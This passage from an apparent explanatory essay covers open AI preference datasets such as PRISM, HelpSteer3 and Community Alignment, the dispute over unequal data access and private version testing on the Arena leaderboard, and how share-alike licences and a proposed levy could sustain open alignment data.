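To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that reflected diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train models towards particular values. Models trained on PRISM's original answers did little better than chance against the untrained ones, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that variety helps but not how well the method captures real people's choices.

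Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. It paid them $28 to $90 an hour, more than double PRISM's rate. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. Because of its size and variety, the dataset largely replaces PRISM for this kind of work, although PRISM's participants came from many more countries.

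### Why companies give data away

NVIDIA commissioned HelpSteer3 from Scale AI and Translated, a language services company, then released it for free. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to support research. NVIDIA probably has a commercial motive too, since it sells the chips developers use for training and gains when more of them can build good models. Meta has users in all five countries it surveyed, and outside researchers may work out for free how its models can serve those users better.

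These motives make company releases more durable than those that depend on volunteers' enthusiasm, but they also limit what companies release. NVIDIA removed prompts and answers that might be unsafe, so HelpSteer3 contains little that would help a developer defend a model against attacks. A company could also withhold data it found embarrassing or useful against a rival.

| Dataset | Contributors | Reward | Size | Languages |
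|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | over 13,500 volunteers | points | 161,443 messages | 35, mainly English and Spanish |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 recruits | £9 an hour | 27,172 messages with rated replies | English |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | over 6,400 vendors' annotators | vendors' pay | 40,476 pairs | English and 13 others |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 annotators | $28–90 an hour | 233,319 comparisons | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi |

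HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment together cover 15 languages, but not Arabic, Bengali or any language native to Africa. The languages they do cover can also have little data. HelpSteer3 has only about 170 pairs in Indonesian, because NVIDIA took its multilingual prompts from conversations that early ChatGPT users had chosen to share, in proportion to how often each language appeared.

### How well open data performs

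Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on several open datasets, then tested how often each one picked the better of two answers. The figures for HelpSteer3 come from two parts of the dataset, each of which did best on one test.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (best part) | 82.4% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM | 76.3% | 66.9% |
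| Skywork | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Using all of HelpSteer3 lowered the scores to 78.5% and 68.9%. Pooling open datasets may therefore not improve results, even though it provides more data.

HelpSteer3 is commissioned data, so these tests do not compare open data with commissioned data. Laboratories keep most of the data they commission private, so outsiders have to compare finished models. NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 to train Meta's Llama 3.3 further, and the model's score on the Arena Hard test rose from 62.4 to 87.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of mid-2024, scored about 79. This is encouraging for open data, but Meta had already trained Llama extensively, an AI judge scored the test, and GPT-4o stayed ahead on data analysis.

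### Arena's votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor to its website types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Visitors can use many models for free, and Arena collects new questions and votes, which it uses to rank the models.

Laboratories now pay for evaluations based on this activity. Reuters reported in January 2026 that investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and released an "Alignment Index" intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real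 use.

Arena makes only a small part of its data fully open. In its January funding announcement, LMArena counted 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 openly released records, or about one for every 345 votes. It has also published the results of many earlier votes without the conversations. Those results are enough to check a ranking but not to train a model. Some questions have to stay private, as with other test data.

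At the time of that announcement, Arena had annualized revenue of $30 million and was collecting about 80 million votes a year. That is roughly 38 cents of revenue per vote, within the range of 10 to 70 cents that Skywork's researchers paid for a human comparison. Arena's voters receive no cash, but running the models they use costs money.

### The dispute over unequal access

Laboratories also get data from Arena without buying it. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer sees every question Arena sends the model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to request data from Arena, which offers only 20% of the records involving that model.

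*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed records of about two million votes on 243 models. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

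Arena data helped developers do well on Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena Hard, which uses questions from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. Unequal access to the data is therefore stronger evidence that the ranking is unfair than that some developers have an advantage in making models better overall.

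Some developers also tested many versions of a model privately and released only one. Meta had 27 such versions on Arena in March 2025. Choosing the highest score rewards luck as well as quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical models, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

This effect is smaller when the scores are more precise. If a company submits 27 identical versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points (roughly what the identical models' margins of error imply), the best will score about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve both the error and the gain.

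Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, argues that the simulation used the wrong statistical model and that the true effect is at least ten times smaller.

Arena defended its policy, telling The Decoder that it tried to meet every developer's request for testing and ranked only the model a developer finally released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, replied that this missed the main point, since a developer could still use the scores to choose which version to release. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company promised to state openly that all developers may test several versions and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions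 at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

New votes correct for luck, because the score of a version that did well by chance will drop, but they don't correct for a developer choosing the version whose style best suits Arena's voters. The promise to let everyone test also helps large laboratories most, because few others have 27 versions to submit. Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this, and their figures on access do not depend on the disputed simulation.

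A separate criticism is that voters reward style over accuracy. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert judgements that compete with Arena's votes, and its result is suspiciously extreme. Coin flips would have disagreed with Surge about as often, so taken literally, the result would mean that Arena's votes contain almost no information. It would be stronger evidence if Surge had drawn the votes at random and its raters had not known which answer won.

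### How a share-alike licence uses the database right

The simplest open licences require only attribution, but in Europe they must also address the database right. Creative Commons' *The European Commission should repeal extra rights for databases* (2017) explains that the organisation's licences have covered this right since 2013. Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, avoids the issue by waiving both copyright and the database right. Creative Commons argued that the database right had done more harm than good.

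OpenStreetMap, a map of the world made by volunteers, relies on the database right to keep its data open. Its Open Database License has a share-alike condition. If a delivery company corrects thousands of streets in its copy of the map and offers the public a service based on it, the company must make the corrected data available on the same terms. If the company only prints a picture of the map, it can sell the picture as long as it credits the source.

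The licence relies on copyright, the database right and contract. In the United States, where copyright does not cover facts, it depends largely on contract. In Europe the database right also applies to people who copy the map without agreeing to a contract. The right had no proven effect on how many databases Europe produced, but it can help volunteers stop a company from taking their work and keeping its improvements proprietary. The right suits maps better than most preference data because volunteers record streets that already exist.

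### Whether share-alike could bind a model

If a European charity releases the tenancy-law demonstrations under OpenStreetMap's licence and a laboratory trains a model on them, the laboratory may not need the charity's permission. If no database right covers the demonstrations, the charity has to rely on copyright in the lawyers' wording or on a contract. The EU's text-and-data-mining exception may allow the training unless the charity has opted out.

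Even if the licence applies, it probably does not require the laboratory to release the model. The share-alike condition covers databases made from the original, and a model's weights are not obviously a database. If a court decided that they were, laboratories could find it easier to claim the database right. But the charity would also have a stronger argument that a model trained on its data is a new version of its database and that the laboratory must share it.

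The condition is more likely to apply to the training data. If the laboratory corrects the demonstrations, merges them with its own and offers the public a model trained on the result, it may have to release the merged dataset. It could probably avoid this by leaving the charity's records unchanged and keeping them separate from its own. The charity would also struggle to find out what the laboratory had done.

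The charity could write a stricter contract that requires anyone who trains on the data to publish the resulting model. Careful companies take such terms seriously. NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's replies in the conversations it used for HelpSteer3, and signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral before releasing answers from two of its models. But a laboratory would be unlikely to publish a model worth hundreds of millions of euros to save €3 million on its own demonstrations. It would not use the charity's data, and tenants would lose the benefit of a better-trained chatbot.

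A weaker condition would require users to share only their corrections and translations of the dataset. This would burden a laboratory much less and would keep improving the shared version, much as OpenStreetMap's licence does for its map.

### Paying to keep a commons going

A licence can keep existing data open without funding new data. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers and donated computing power, PRISM was a one-off study, and HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment depend on their companies' priorities. Arena has a steady income, but part of it comes from information it does not give away.

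Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), an October submission to a European Commission consultation, proposes a fund for the "open information ecosystem", paid for by a levy. Open data could remain free to use, but companies that benefit from it could not leave others to pay for it, because a levy is compulsory. The proposal does not specify a rate or who would pay. If AI companies paid 0.1% on European sales of €10 billion, an invented figure, the fund would receive €10 million a year, enough for three datasets the size of the tenancy-law set.

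Many claimants, from online encyclopedias to library archives, would compete for the fund, and alignment data might get little of it. Creative Commons also wants research institutes to be able to publish the datasets they use for text and data mining. That would cost little and could save universities from having to seek several permissions before releasing a combined dataset of tenants' opinions.

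The proposal rules out a remuneration right, which would entitle individual rightholders to payment. This makes sense if the aim is to produce more data. Sharing €3 million among OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers would give each about €220 for work already done, while the same money could pay for 30,000 new expert demonstrations.
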